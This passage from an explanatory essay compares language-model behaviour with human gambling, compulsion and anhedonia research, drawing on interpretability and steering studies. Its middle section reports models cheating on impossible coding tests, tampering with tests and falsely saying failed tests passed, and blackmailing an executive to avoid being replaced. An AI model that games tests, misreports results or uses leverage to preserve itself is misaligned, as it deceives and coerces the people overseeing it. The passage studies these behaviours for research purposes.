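| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% |

All six were small or inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. Some of the bankruptcies also did not involve chasing. In 320 of the 769 games with free bets in which Gemini went bankrupt, it lost everything on its first bet, before it had any losses to recover.

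Any loss chasing existed only within the model's context, so a model could not chase its losses from one game to the next as a person can.

### Why freedom to bet leads to ruin

Free betting allows larger bets as well as more choice. To separate the two, Lee and colleagues set the same maximum for both betting rules. The model either had to bet the maximum every round or could choose any amount up to that maximum. They tested three models with all five additions in the prompt. At a maximum of $70, free choice raised the bankruptcy rate from 0% to 40% for GPT-4o-mini, from 2% to 56% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 20% to 62% for Gemini. The average gap between the rules ranged from 7 percentage points at a $10 maximum to 45 at $70.

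The models with free choice made smaller bets but went bankrupt more often, partly because they played for longer. At the $70 maximum, Gemini played every game under both rules. It played about three rounds and bet $188 in total per game with forced bets, compared with about six rounds and $282 with free bets. The larger total doesn't explain the whole gap, because free choice still led to more bankruptcies in all 24 comparisons the researchers made at equal total amounts bet.

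A further experiment with LLaMA added one freedom at a time:

| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds | Average bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $70 | 2% | 18% | 1.0 | $67.80 |
| Model picks once, up to $70 | 5% | 45% | 1.9 | $36.60 |
| Model picks every round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | 15.9 | $30.90 |
| Model picks every round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | 15.1 | $31.10 |

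Letting LLaMA revise its bet accounts for almost the entire increase. Lee and colleagues conclude that the damage comes from choosing the bet after a loss. That is plausible, but the rule also let LLaMA revise its bet after a win, and in the main experiment the models raised r by 28% after a single win. Comparing a version that allows revision only after losses with one that allows it only after wins would show whether they are right. The table also shows that LLaMA was ruined by continuing to make moderate bets rather than by making huge ones, which fits the part of the clinical definition about continuing to play.

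Some of this behavior may come from failing to work out the odds. In another experiment with a $70 maximum, the researchers told the models that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once was best. When the models could choose their bet sizes, this cut bankruptcy from 32% to 2% for Gemini, from 15% to 0% for Gemma, and from 82% to 47% for LLaMA. LLaMA's remaining bankruptcies look more like compulsion, but a model of its size may also be poor at applying such an instruction.

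### Goals that keep moving

In an investment game, Lee and colleagues found that language models gambled less safely when they planned to stop at a set amount, such as $150, than when they had no plan. In each round, the six models could leave with their money or choose one of three gambles, each of which lost 10% of the investment on average. The safest paid 1.8 times the investment half of the time, and the riskiest paid 9 times the investment one time in ten.

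Asking the models to set their own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. Asking them only to maximise their final balance made no difference. With a target, they also chose the riskiest gamble more often, although it offered no better return on average. In 25–37% of games with a target, the model raised its stated target during play, so the target did not work as a stopping rule. The effect of setting a target on bankruptcy was clear in five models and close to zero in Gemma.

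### Did the prompts suggest the behaviour?

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, object that half of the slot-machine prompts told the models about possible hidden patterns. This hint describes one of the false beliefs the study was meant to detect, and Schulz and Scheuber point out that the reasoning scored as an illusion of control was most prominent with those prompts. If the hint caused the betting, the study shows only that models act on misleading instructions.

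The hint about patterns cannot explain all of the betting. Across four of the models, 11.5% of free-betting games still ended in bankruptcy when the prompt had none of the five additions. LLaMA's gap between fixed and free betting was stable across four kinds of prompt, two of which lacked the hint. Requests to set a target or maximise reward raised bankruptcy more than the hint did. The investment game never mentioned patterns, but its results support only the finding about goals.

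The objection is more serious for the experiment with matched maximums. Its large gaps come from a prompt with all five additions, including the hint. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini never went bankrupt under either betting rule. Gemini did, but at two of the four maximums it went bankrupt more often with forced bets. GPT-4o-mini also showed the gap when the researchers pooled all 32 prompts, but half of those contained the hint. Freedom to choose may therefore be harmful only when the prompt also encourages play.

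The models' stated reasons offer some evidence about what they were doing. Talk of recovering losses became more common with free betting in five of the six models. Talk of patterns, counted only where the prompt had no hint, rose in four models but fell in Gemini and LLaMA, the two that went bankrupt most often. This resembles the roulette result, where people raised their bets without becoming more confident. The evidence from stated reasons is weak because it comes from keyword counts. One of the paper's examples of loss-recovery language, from GPT-4.1-mini, warns that raising bets after three losses could use up the money.

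### Steering the bets

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network computes a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can "steer" a model by adding a fixed pattern to these numbers, then check whether its behaviour changes. Lee and colleagues did this with LLaMA and Gemma. To get the pattern, they subtracted the average activations in rounds with unusually small bets from the average in rounds with unusually large ones, after allowing for the balance and the number of rounds played.

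Removing this pattern cut the average bet from 6.6% to 2.8% of the balance in Gemma and from 21.1% to 15.9% in LLaMA. Adding it at the highest strength raised bets more than adding random patterns of the same size did. Another pattern, taken from a statistical model that predicted how aggressively the models were betting, had no such effect. A monitor could therefore detect risky betting from activity that does not control it.

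The researchers built the successful pattern from bet sizes, so its effect on bet sizes is not surprising. The test doesn't show that the models keep track of their losses or try to win them back. Adding the pattern had a stronger effect after a loss than after a win, which is the best evidence of a link with chasing, but the researchers tested this only in Gemma.

### Desperation and cheating

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) started by looking for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rather than by studying its behaviour. The researchers listed 171 emotion words and asked the model to write short stories about characters who felt each one. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded the activation pattern characteristic of each emotion, which they called an emotion vector. The vectors respond to more than emotional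 words. When a user reported taking larger and larger doses of a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. Anthropic does not take this as evidence that the model feels anything.

The researchers then gave Claude coding tasks that it could not complete honestly, such as adding a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" vector was low on the first attempt and rose after each failure. It peaked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the general problem, and fell once the shortcut worked. Steering with the "desperate" vector increased this kind of cheating, and steering with the "calm" vector reduced it.

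Claude's output did not always show the state that caused it to cheat. Reducing the "calm" vector led Claude to cheat with outbursts in capital letters and celebrate when the tests passed. Increasing the "desperate" vector caused just as much extra cheating, but in some cases Claude's written reasoning was composed and methodical.

The same two vectors affected how often Claude resorted to blackmail in a test where it played an email assistant at a fictional company. Claude learned from emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed people in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. The "desperate" vector raised this rate and the "calm" vector lowered it. Moderate "anger" also raised it, but strong "anger" led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which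 destroyed its leverage. Reducing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail.

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a broader state in three open models. They had each model write stories in which everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, went well or badly. The stories contained no cheating, and the instructions banned emotional words. The difference in average activations between the two kinds of story gave a pattern they call "task badness". This pattern grew stronger when they told a model that its fix had failed more times, up to about ten failures, but not when they changed the reported running time of the test.

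In Qwen3.6-27B, task badness rose over the ten turns before the model tampered with an impossible test and fell sharply afterwards. It stayed high in runs where Qwen kept failing honestly. On one task, Qwen cheated 97% of the time. Subtracting the task-badness pattern cut this to 39%, and subtracting the desperation pattern cut it to 64%. Qwen still identified the test as impossible, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. Reaching the level of task badness at which other runs cheated did not always lead to cheating, since 73% of the honest runs also reached it.

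These results have limits. The effective doses were about ten times larger than the natural rise before a cheat. Doubling the dose that cut cheating to 39% eliminated it, but only because Qwen could no longer recognise failure. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that a failed test had passed. The models also differed. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was high in failing runs whether or not the model went on to cheat, although subtracting the pattern still reduced cheating.

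Desperation and loss chasing lead to different kinds of persistence, though they may look alike. A gambler who chases losses sticks with a losing strategy, whereas Qwen gave up on honest fixes and cheated instead. The equivalent at a slot machine would be to stop playing. Lee and colleagues did not measure desperation, so it is unclear whether it would make a model bet more or stop betting. Researchers could find out by steering a model with the "desperate" vector while it gambles.

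### Mood as averaged prediction error

Mood offers another possible link between past failures and present choices. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, review experiments in which people's happiness depended on whether things were going better than expected, not on how much they had won. Eldar and Yael Niv, one of the review's co-authors, have proposed that mood tracks recent prediction errors and also changes how rewarding an outcome seems. A simple version, with mood m, is:

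m ← m + η(δ − m)

perceived reward = r + fm

Here η sets how quickly mood changes and f sets how strongly mood affects the perception of new outcomes. Suppose a player starts with a neutral mood and expects to break even, then loses $10 three times. With η and f both at 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the third loss seems like a loss of $14.13. After it, the player values the gamble at −$3.35, compared with −$2.71 if mood had no effect.

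This can be useful when rewards rise or fall together. If several trees in an orchard have less fruit than expected, an animal in a worsening mood lowers its expectations of the other trees faster. It can also become a harmful cycle in which a bad mood makes outcomes seem worse and the resulting disappointment worsens the mood. Eldar and colleagues suggest that such cycles contribute to depression and, when they swing in both directions, to bipolar disorder.

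Mood alone does not explain loss chasing. In the example, it makes the gamble less attractive after each loss, and the experiments that Eldar and colleagues review found that good mood increases risk-taking. The theory therefore fits the rise in the models' bets after wins better than the larger rise after losses. If bad surprises barely lowered a gambler's expectations, the gambler would stay too optimistic and could keep betting while repeated disappointments made them miserable. Eldar and colleagues suggest that this is one reason depression and risk-taking often occur together.

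Failures add to task badness, as they do to a bad mood, but task badness might track the failures themselves instead of surprise. If Qwen came to expect its fixes to fail, its prediction errors would shrink, and a mood that averages those errors would return to normal. Task badness stayed high until the end of the honest runs, so either Qwen never stopped expecting success or the pattern isn't an average of prediction errors. Researchers could test this by telling a model in advance that its next ten attempts will fail. If the pattern tracks surprise, those failures should raise it much less.

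Moods also carry over to unrelated activities. In an experiment by Eldar and Niv, people won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune between two slot-machine games. Among those who described themselves as emotionally unstable, winners later preferred the machines from the second game, and losers preferred those from the first. Anthropic found that its emotion vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current output, and do not follow the model's own state over time. When Claude writes a story, for example, they temporarily track the character's emotions. The "desperate" vector is therefore closer to a brief emotional reaction than to a mood. If failing a series of coding tests changed how a model bet in an unrelated game later in the same conversation, that would be better evidence of a mood.

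## Compulsion as weak planning or strong habit

Some agents keep repeating an action that isn't helping, unlike Qwen, which eventually gave up on its honest fixes. Compulsion means repeating an action despite its unwanted consequences. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may wash their hands or check a lock repeatedly, and they typically recognise that this is excessive but cannot stop.

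Two leading theories explain compulsion as a fault in how a person controls actions. In one, people with compulsions plan badly, so their habits take over by default. In the other, their habits have become strong enough to override sound plans. Either fault could lead someone to wash too much, so watching the behaviour is not enough to choose between the theories.

### Working for a worthless outcome

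The standard test of habit is outcome devaluation, which Adams and Dickinson developed with rats. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the food unattractive, by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats the food. They return the rat to the lever but deliver no food, so that it can't learn anything new during the test. After moderate training, rats press less for the devalued food than for food they still want, but after extensive training they keep pressing.

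A rat can stop pressing the lever at once only if it knows that the lever produces this food and judges the food by what it wants now. A rat that keeps pressing may lack that knowledge or fail to use it, which would be weak planning. Or the sight of the lever may trigger the press regardless of what the rat knows, which would be a habit.

Claire Gillan and colleagues were the first to use such a test with OCD patients. The volunteers learned by trial and error which responses earned points, and the experimenters then told them that some outcomes were now worthless. The patients kept responding for those outcomes more often than healthy people did. The review *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder* adds that the patients had learned which response went with each cue, but knew less about which outcome each response produced. This fits weak planning, because planning depends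 on knowing what each response will produce.

A later experiment with electric shocks suggests instead that OCD patients form habits faster than healthy people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes how the patients did as well as healthy people after three practice trials with each warning signal. After another 30 trials with each signal, the patients more often kept avoiding a shock that could no longer happen. If they had simply planned badly, they should have struggled after the brief training too.

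### Five failures to create habits

If repetition builds habits, enough practice should make healthy people fail the devaluation test too. In an earlier study of 31 people, those who had practised pressing keys for snacks over three days were more likely than those who had practised for one day to keep pressing for a snack they had just eaten their fill of. De Wit and colleagues tried to produce a similar effect in five experiments between 2011 and 2016, and failed every time.

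In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists. A white shape on the left or right of the screen warned of a shock to the wrist on that side, and one in the centre meant no shock was coming. Some students practised twice with each signal, and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students it was safe. A student acting from habit would keep pressing the pedal for that wrist, but longer practice did not make this more common.

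De Wit and colleagues conclude that patients who fail such tests probably have weak goal-directed control, since the results do not seem to depend on how strong a habit is. This is a reasonable criticism of the tests but weaker evidence against the habit theory, because thirty-three presses of a pedal are very few compared with years of washing. The conclusion also does not explain why patients in the earlier shock experiment did worse only after more practice.

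Later studies have not settled the matter. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training on a phone app created habits, but the people who used the app most were more likely to remain goal-directed. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used a different test, in which responding began to prevent the reward, and did not detect habits.

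The devaluation itself can also fail. *The evaluation of devaluation* warns that a poor procedure makes goal-directed actions look like habits. For example, someone who is full may keep pressing for snacks to eat later. The study therefore made one outcome cost money, so that nobody would have a reason to want it.

### The two-step task

Much of the research on compulsion uses the two-step task, which measures planning without making any outcome worthless. In the version that Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues (2016) used in *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, a player first chooses between two patterns, here called left and right. Left leads to a blue screen 70% of the time and an orange screen 30%, and right does the reverse. Each screen then offers two more patterns to choose between, each with its own chance of paying 25 cents. Those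 chances drift between 25% and 75%, so the player must keep learning.

Suppose a player chooses left, unexpectedly lands on orange, and wins. Model-free control makes the player more likely to choose left again, because left came before a win. Model-based control makes the player more likely to choose right, because right leads to orange more often.

To put numbers on this, suppose that each screen has a single value, all values start at 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.4. The win raises the value of orange to 0.5 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.7. A model-free learner that credits its first choice with the win raises the value of left to 0.7 by the same sum, and leaves right at 0.5. A model-based learner works out both values from the odds of reaching each screen:

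Q(left) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56

Q(right) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

Researchers usually treat a player as a mixture of the two:

Q = w Q(model-based) + (1 − w) Q(model-free)

The weight w runs from 0 for a purely model-free player to 1 for a purely model-based one. In the example, the player comes to prefer right once w is above about 0.71:

| First choice | Model-free value | Model-based value | Mixture with w = 0.5 | Mixture with w = 0.8 |
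|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Right | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

If left had led to blue as expected and the player had won there, both kinds of control would have favoured left. They favour different choices only after unlikely transitions, so researchers need many trials to estimate w.

Gillan and colleagues gave the task and a set of psychiatric questionnaires to 548 members of the public online, and later to another 1,413. In the smaller group, model-based learning was 14% lower for each standard deviation increase in OCD symptoms, but it had no clear relationship with depression or anxiety. In the larger group, model-based learning was also lower in people with higher scores for OCD, eating disorders, impulsivity or alcohol addiction.

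The researchers then analysed all 209 questions together to see which symptoms tended to occur in the same people, which produced three dimensions. Each standard deviation increase on the one they called "Compulsive Behavior and Intrusive Thought" went with a 17% reduction in model-based learning, while the dimensions for anxious depression and social withdrawal did not predict a reduction.

These effects are too small to diagnose anyone. Gillan and colleagues calculated that they would need more than 1,200 people for a good chance of repeating their first result. Older people also planned less but reported fewer symptoms on every questionnaire, so weak planning doesn't always come with compulsion. *Comparison of the Association Between Goal-Directed Planning and Self-reported Compulsivity* studied 285 patients with OCD, generalised anxiety disorder or both. Patients who scored higher for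 compulsivity planned less, but an OCD diagnosis made no difference to how much they planned.

### What the two-step task measures

In the 2016 study, the model-free part of people's choices did not vary with any of their symptoms. Gillan and colleagues argue that this doesn't count against the theory of excess habit, because the model-free measure does not predict who will fail a devaluation test and does not seem to detect habits that build up slowly. In the phone-app study, model-free learning was even associated with goal-directed behaviour. The two-step task can therefore detect weak planning, but it can't show whether a person also has strong habits.

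Its measure of planning is open to dispute too. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, found that people given more detailed instructions made mainly model-based choices, with little or no model-free influence. The preprint, *Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners in the two-stage task*, reports that many players misunderstand the task in important ways. A player who plans perfectly but has the rules wrong can appear to mix model-based and model-free control. Gillan and colleagues did require volunteers to pass a three-question quiz before playing, but let them retake it as often as they needed.

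The opposite mistake is also possible because some model-free strategies can look model-based, as *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed through simulation. For example, a player could learn the rule "after a win on the unlikely screen, switch" and follow it without predicting anything.

Compulsive people may do worse at the task because they have learned its structure poorly, rather than because they plan poorly. Seow, Benoit and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Planning Deficits in Compulsivity Are Linked to Faulty Neural Representations*, recorded the brain activity of 192 people during the task and found evidence consistent with this. *Impaired goal-directed planning in transdiagnostic compulsivity is explained by uncertainty* likewise attributes the planning deficit to uncertainty about how the task works. Engineers could test this more directly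 in an artificial agent by giving it the correct odds and seeing whether its choices improve.

### Model-free training can produce a planner

The terms "model-free" and "model-based" can describe either how an agent learned or how it chooses, and the two need not match. Jane Wang and colleagues showed this in 2018 with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. They trained it on the two-step task with a model-free method and then froze its weights. The network still learned within each game from the information it carried forward, and its choices followed the model-based pattern, in which it tended to switch after a win on the unlikely screen.

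GPT-3, an early large language model, is a second example. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment in which it played the task as a text game and showed signs of planning, although its developers had trained it mainly to predict the next word. The objection from Akam and colleagues applies to both results, since a network could have learned the switching rule without planning. GPT-3 may also have read about the task. Partway through a game, a harder test would change where left and right lead and give no rewards while the agent learned the new odds. A planner would then change its first choice straight away, but an agent that had only learned the switching rule would not.

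An engineer can't conclude that a language model acts from habit just because it was trained with policy gradients, and a model that plans on one task may not plan on another. For each suspected compulsion, a useful test is whether the model knows the right answer but fails to act on it. A model counts as knowing an answer if its reasoning reaches that answer, or if it gives the answer when interrupted and asked.

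### Reasoning that goes in circles

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. Some get stuck repeating the same text until they run out of space. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 700 problems that tend to cause this, including long divisions, logical paradoxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They counted loops of repeated digits separately from loops of repeated statements.

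All kinds of model produced loops of digits, but loops of statements occurred mostly in reasoning models. Qwen3-8B looped on statements in 10.4% of the problems, compared with 1.7% for its base model. The highest rate, 44.9%, was for a small model trained to imitate the larger DeepSeek-R1. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both using extended reasoning, looped on statements in only 0.3%. These models all date from 2025 or earlier.

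A loop of statements usually began when the model could not solve the problem but kept trying. It wrote a burst of sentences starting with words such as "But" and "Wait". The wording of these sentences varied, but their meaning had already begun to repeat. Once the model was repeating itself word for word, it predicted each next word with almost complete certainty.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, explain how such a loop can start. Suppose a teacher model takes the correct next step 70% of the time and goes back to the beginning 30% of the time. A student model trained to imitate it can't distinguish the correct step from four others. The student's closest imitation is to split the 70% evenly among the five steps, giving each 14%, and to go back 30% of the time. Going back is now the student's most likely single action, although the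 teacher usually moves on.

Whether the student gets out of the loop depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. At a temperature of zero, the student always picks the most likely action, so it goes back every time. At a temperature of 1, it takes the correct step 14% of the time. If every other step returns it to the beginning, it needs about seven attempts on average, compared with 1.4 for the teacher. A higher temperature therefore gets the student out of the loop, but the student still hasn't learned which step is right.

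Real models followed this pattern on problems from a mathematics competition. At a temperature of zero, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while its teacher looped in 4%. The small model looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. Higher temperatures removed most of the looping, but the small model's answers remained much longer than its teacher's.

In these cases, the model usually seems unable to find a next step. On one problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating a fact about how to form two-letter words. When Pipis and colleagues gave its teacher model the text from just before the final loop, the teacher made progress. OpenThinker3-1.5B lacked a good next step, which is closer to weak planning than to a habit that overrides a plan.

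But once a loop has started, it strengthens much as a habit does. Pipis and colleagues note that the more often a model makes a repetition, the more confident it grows in it. Psychiatric models describe part of this as stickiness (κ), the tendency to repeat a choice whatever its outcome. κ adds a bonus to the option chosen last time. Between two equally valuable options, an agent with κ = 1 repeats its last choice 73% of the time, and an agent with κ = 5 does so more than 99% of the time. In a reasoning loop, κ would have to rise with every repetition and return to normal in a new conversation.

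High stickiness is not a reliable sign of a compulsive disorder in people. In *Computational modelling of reinforcement learning and functional neuroimaging of probabilistic reversal*, Zühlsdorff, Verdejo-Román and colleagues (2023) compared 18 people with gambling disorder, 20 with cocaine use disorder and 18 healthy volunteers. The gamblers seemed less sticky than the healthy volunteers, although the evidence was weak and the groups were small.

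### Checking too much

Checking is a common compulsion in people, and a coding agent can similarly keep reworking a program that already runs. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that, during tests of its research ability, the model sometimes kept changing a working solution and introduced bugs late in the process.

Some checking is worthwhile, but only while the expected gain exceeds the effort. Suppose that a program has a 5% chance of containing a bug that would lose the agent 100 points, and that each check deducts 1 point and finds 80% of bugs. The first check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 points, so the agent should make it. If it finds nothing, the chance of a bug falls to about 1%, and a second check is worth only 0.8 points, less than the point it deducts, so an agent that keeps checking is wasting effort.

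An agent could keep checking or changing a working program for reasons other than habit. It may wrongly believe that a bug is still likely, or its training may not have penalized checking. If the task rewards faster code, it also makes sense to keep working on a program that already runs. Claude's late changes introduced bugs, but that doesn't show it knew it should have stopped.

There is a similar disagreement about patients. The review *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control* contrasts the habit theory with cognitive-behavioural theories, in which compulsions serve a purpose, such as preventing harm. Under those theories, a person who checks the stove ten times may be planning competently from an exaggerated fear of fire. Under the habit theory, the urge to check comes first, and the person makes up the fear afterwards as an explanation. A model's written reasons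 for another round of checks could also be made up afterwards, so they are weak evidence about why it checks.

### Writing 48 and knowing it is 24

The clearest case of a model that failed to act on its own conclusions comes from the same system card. During training, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes switched back and forth between two answers in its reasoning, which Anthropic called "answer thrashing". In one geometry problem, the model calculated several times that a triangle's area was 24 cm², but kept writing 48. It wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident," and joked about being possessed. After one last correct calculation, it gave 48 as its final answer.

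Anthropic often found this behaviour on problems where the answer key used in training was wrong. In this case, the key had given the model a higher reward for answering 48. Researchers traced the answer to a pattern of activity inside the network that promoted writing "48" and was already active while the model was reading the problem. Anthropic concluded that the model had memorised the wrong answer, which then competed with its reasoning. Anthropic did not see such distressed behaviour in ordinary trial use.

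This is much closer to excess habit than a reasoning loop is. The problem acts as a cue that triggers a previously rewarded response, even though the model has just calculated a different answer. The evidence for habit is incomplete, however, because the outcome had never lost its value. Training still rewarded 48, so a model that planned to maximise its reward would also have written 48. The transcript doesn't read like such a plan, since the model called the answer an accident, but a proper test would have to make 48 worthless. Anthropic could tell the model that the key had changed to 24 and record its first answer before any further training.

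### Confidence and action in patients

*Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence* (Vaghi, Luyckx and colleagues, 2017) found a comparable gap between knowledge and action in OCD patients. In the study, 24 patients and 25 healthy people used a bucket to catch particles that flew from the centre of a circle towards its edge. Before each particle flew, they placed the bucket somewhere on the edge and rated how confident they were. The particles landed around the same point for a while, with some scatter, and then the point suddenly moved.

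A good player moves the bucket a long way after a real change but ignores ordinary scatter. The learning rate here is the distance the player moved the bucket as a fraction of the last miss. It averaged 0.31 for healthy volunteers and 0.52 for patients. After a miss of 20 degrees, a typical healthy volunteer would move the bucket about 6 degrees and a typical patient about 10.

The patients' confidence, however, was as accurate as everyone else's. It fell after a real change and recovered as they saw more particles. They had learned where the particles were likely to land but kept chasing the latest one. The link between changes in confidence and changes in action was less than half as strong in patients as in healthy people (0.05 compared with 0.12), and weakest in those with the most severe symptoms.

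Not every study has found this gap. *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting* found that the link between confidence and action was no weaker in more compulsive people, and it mentions two small studies of OCD patients with the same result. Its sample may have been too small to detect a gap, and it used a different kind of task.

The patients gave too much weight to the newest evidence, whereas Claude ignored its newest calculation and based its final answer on something it had memorised. They share only a failure to act on accurate knowledge. Researchers could make the comparison closer by asking a model to rate its confidence in 24 and in 48 before each answer, then measuring how well those ratings predict what it writes. OpenAI's o3 admitted that its cheating was unwanted, but it would be a less suitable subject because cheating improved its score.

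### An experiment on which the theories disagree

Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation experiment that could distinguish between the two theories in a machine. An agent learns by trial and error which response to each cue earns which outcome. One copy trains briefly, and an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenters then make an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it no longer has value. Finally, they test both copies without feedback, so neither can learn from the test.

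If an agent keeps responding for the worthless outcome, the theories make opposite predictions about three further results:

| Test | Weak planning | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| Compare brief and long training | Both copies keep responding about equally | Only the copy with long training keeps responding |
| Ask which outcome each response earns | The agent's knowledge is poor | The agent's knowledge is intact |
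| Silence the pathway from cue to response | The agent still responds for the worthless outcome | The agent stops responding for it |

The silencing test would provide the best evidence. A language model's training data includes descriptions of habits, so the model might keep responding after long training because people in those descriptions do. Silencing changes the network but not its input text, so any change in behaviour must come from the change to the network.

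Researchers must find a pathway for habit that is separate from the one for planning, which is difficult because a language model may use the same parts of its network for both. They could start with answer thrashing, because Anthropic had already found activity that promoted the answer 48. If suppressing that activity made the model answer 24, the result would favour excess habit. If the model still answered 48, the cause would have to be elsewhere.

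The experimenters would also need to check that the devaluation had worked. De Wit and colleagues asked their students to rate, from 0 to 100, how sure they were that the disconnected shock would not come. A language model might doubt what it is told, or respond only because its instructions ask for a response. Keeping another outcome valuable would help, because an agent that understood the change should stop responding only for the worthless one.

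Some results would fit neither theory. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* (Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues, 2019) studied what happened when patients' actions began to make less difference to the outcome. According to the review *Opening new vistas on obsessive-compulsive disorder with the observing response task*, the patients noticed the change but failed to adjust. An agent like this might keep responding after brief training even though its knowledge was intact. It would then match weak planning on one test and excess habit on another. Its fault might be in using what it knows, a fault that the table's version of weak planning does not cover.

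Both theories may also be partly right. *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder* argues that weak planning may allow a person to rely more on habit. Researchers could test this in an artificial agent by weakening its planning while leaving its cue-to-response pathway unchanged. If the agent then began to fail the devaluation test, and stopped responding for the worthless outcome when researchers silenced the pathway, a habit of ordinary strength would have been enough to cause the compulsion once planning was weak.

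## Anhedonia as weak reward sensitivity or costly effort

Anhedonia is a loss of interest or pleasure in things a person used to enjoy, and it is one of the two main symptoms of a depressive episode. *The neurobiology of motivational anhedonia in patients with depression* points out that the DSM-5 includes diminished interest as well as diminished pleasure. An anhedonic agent does little even when a reward is available, unlike a compulsive agent, which keeps doing something that no longer helps.

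Someone who has stopped going to concerts might no longer enjoy the music. They might enjoy it but fail to learn from a good evening that the next concert is worth attending. Or they might expect to enjoy it but decide that the journey is too much effort. *Happy or not?* describes a similar distinction that Michael Treadway and David Zald drew in 2011. They separated a loss of pleasure in a reward from a loss of pleasure in looking forward to it, and treated decisions about whether to pursue it as a further component.

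Depressed patients may still enjoy a reward once they have it. In *Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression*, 52 depressed patients and 51 healthy people rated how much they wanted and liked food, both before and while eating it. The patients wanted the food less beforehand than the healthy people did, but did not like it less. This result makes the patients easier to compare with a standard reinforcement-learning agent, which cannot lose enjoyment but can learn too little from reward or give too much weight to the effort of getting it.

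### A smaller reward or slower learning

Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013), in *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, asked which part of the learning rule goes wrong. They used the same rule as the earlier comparison of slow and insensitive learners, with Q for the value of an action:

Q ← Q + α(ρr − Q)

If dopamine carries the prediction error, ρr − Q, a weak dopamine signal shrinks the whole error, which has the same effect as a lower learning rate, α. A lower reward sensitivity, ρ, shrinks only the reward term, ρr, so the learned value, Q, levels off too low. If anhedonia lowers ρ and not α, the fault arises before the brain computes the prediction error.

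Huys and colleagues reanalysed 392 sessions with 313 people from six experiments. On each trial, a face without a mouth appeared, then a mouth either 11.5 or 13 mm long flashed for a tenth of a second. People pressed one key for a short mouth and another for a long one. Nobody told them that correct answers earned a reward 75% of the time for one mouth and only 30% for the other. A person who was unsure could earn more by guessing the mouth that was rewarded more often, and people who respond normally to reward gradually develop a bias towards it.

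Among the 255 people who completed all the questionnaires, those with higher scores for anhedonic depression had a lower ρ. No measure of anhedonia was related to α. In a single experiment with 24 volunteers, a low dose of pramipexole, which probably reduces bursts of dopamine, mainly lowered α rather than ρ.

The evidence for these findings is mixed. For the patients with depression, the data strongly favoured a difference in ρ over a difference in α, but neither explanation did much better than a model in which patients and healthy people did not differ. A second questionnaire measure of anhedonia was unrelated to ρ.

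The parameter ρ describes how strongly a reward affects later choices, not how pleasant the reward is. Huys and colleagues class this effect as wanting. They cite several studies in which people with higher anhedonia scores found sugar water just as pleasant as other people did.

### Dull rewards or erratic choices

Huys and colleagues also acknowledge that their task cannot separate ρ from the inverse temperature, β, since choices depend only on their product. Suppose two buttons each pay 1 point, one of them 75% of the time and the other 30%. After long practice, their average values are 0.75ρ and 0.30ρ, and the softmax rule turns the difference into choices:

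| Person | ρ | β | Values of the buttons | Chooses the better button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 4 | 1 | 3.00 and 1.20 | 86% |
| Insensitive to reward | 1 | 1 | 0.75 and 0.30 | 61% |
| Erratic | 4 | 0.25 | 3.00 and 1.20 | 61% |

*Depression is associated with reduced outcome sensitivity* treats the two descriptions as equivalent. Choices alone can distinguish them only if the task includes a fixed cost, such as effort.

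### Later studies of reward in depression

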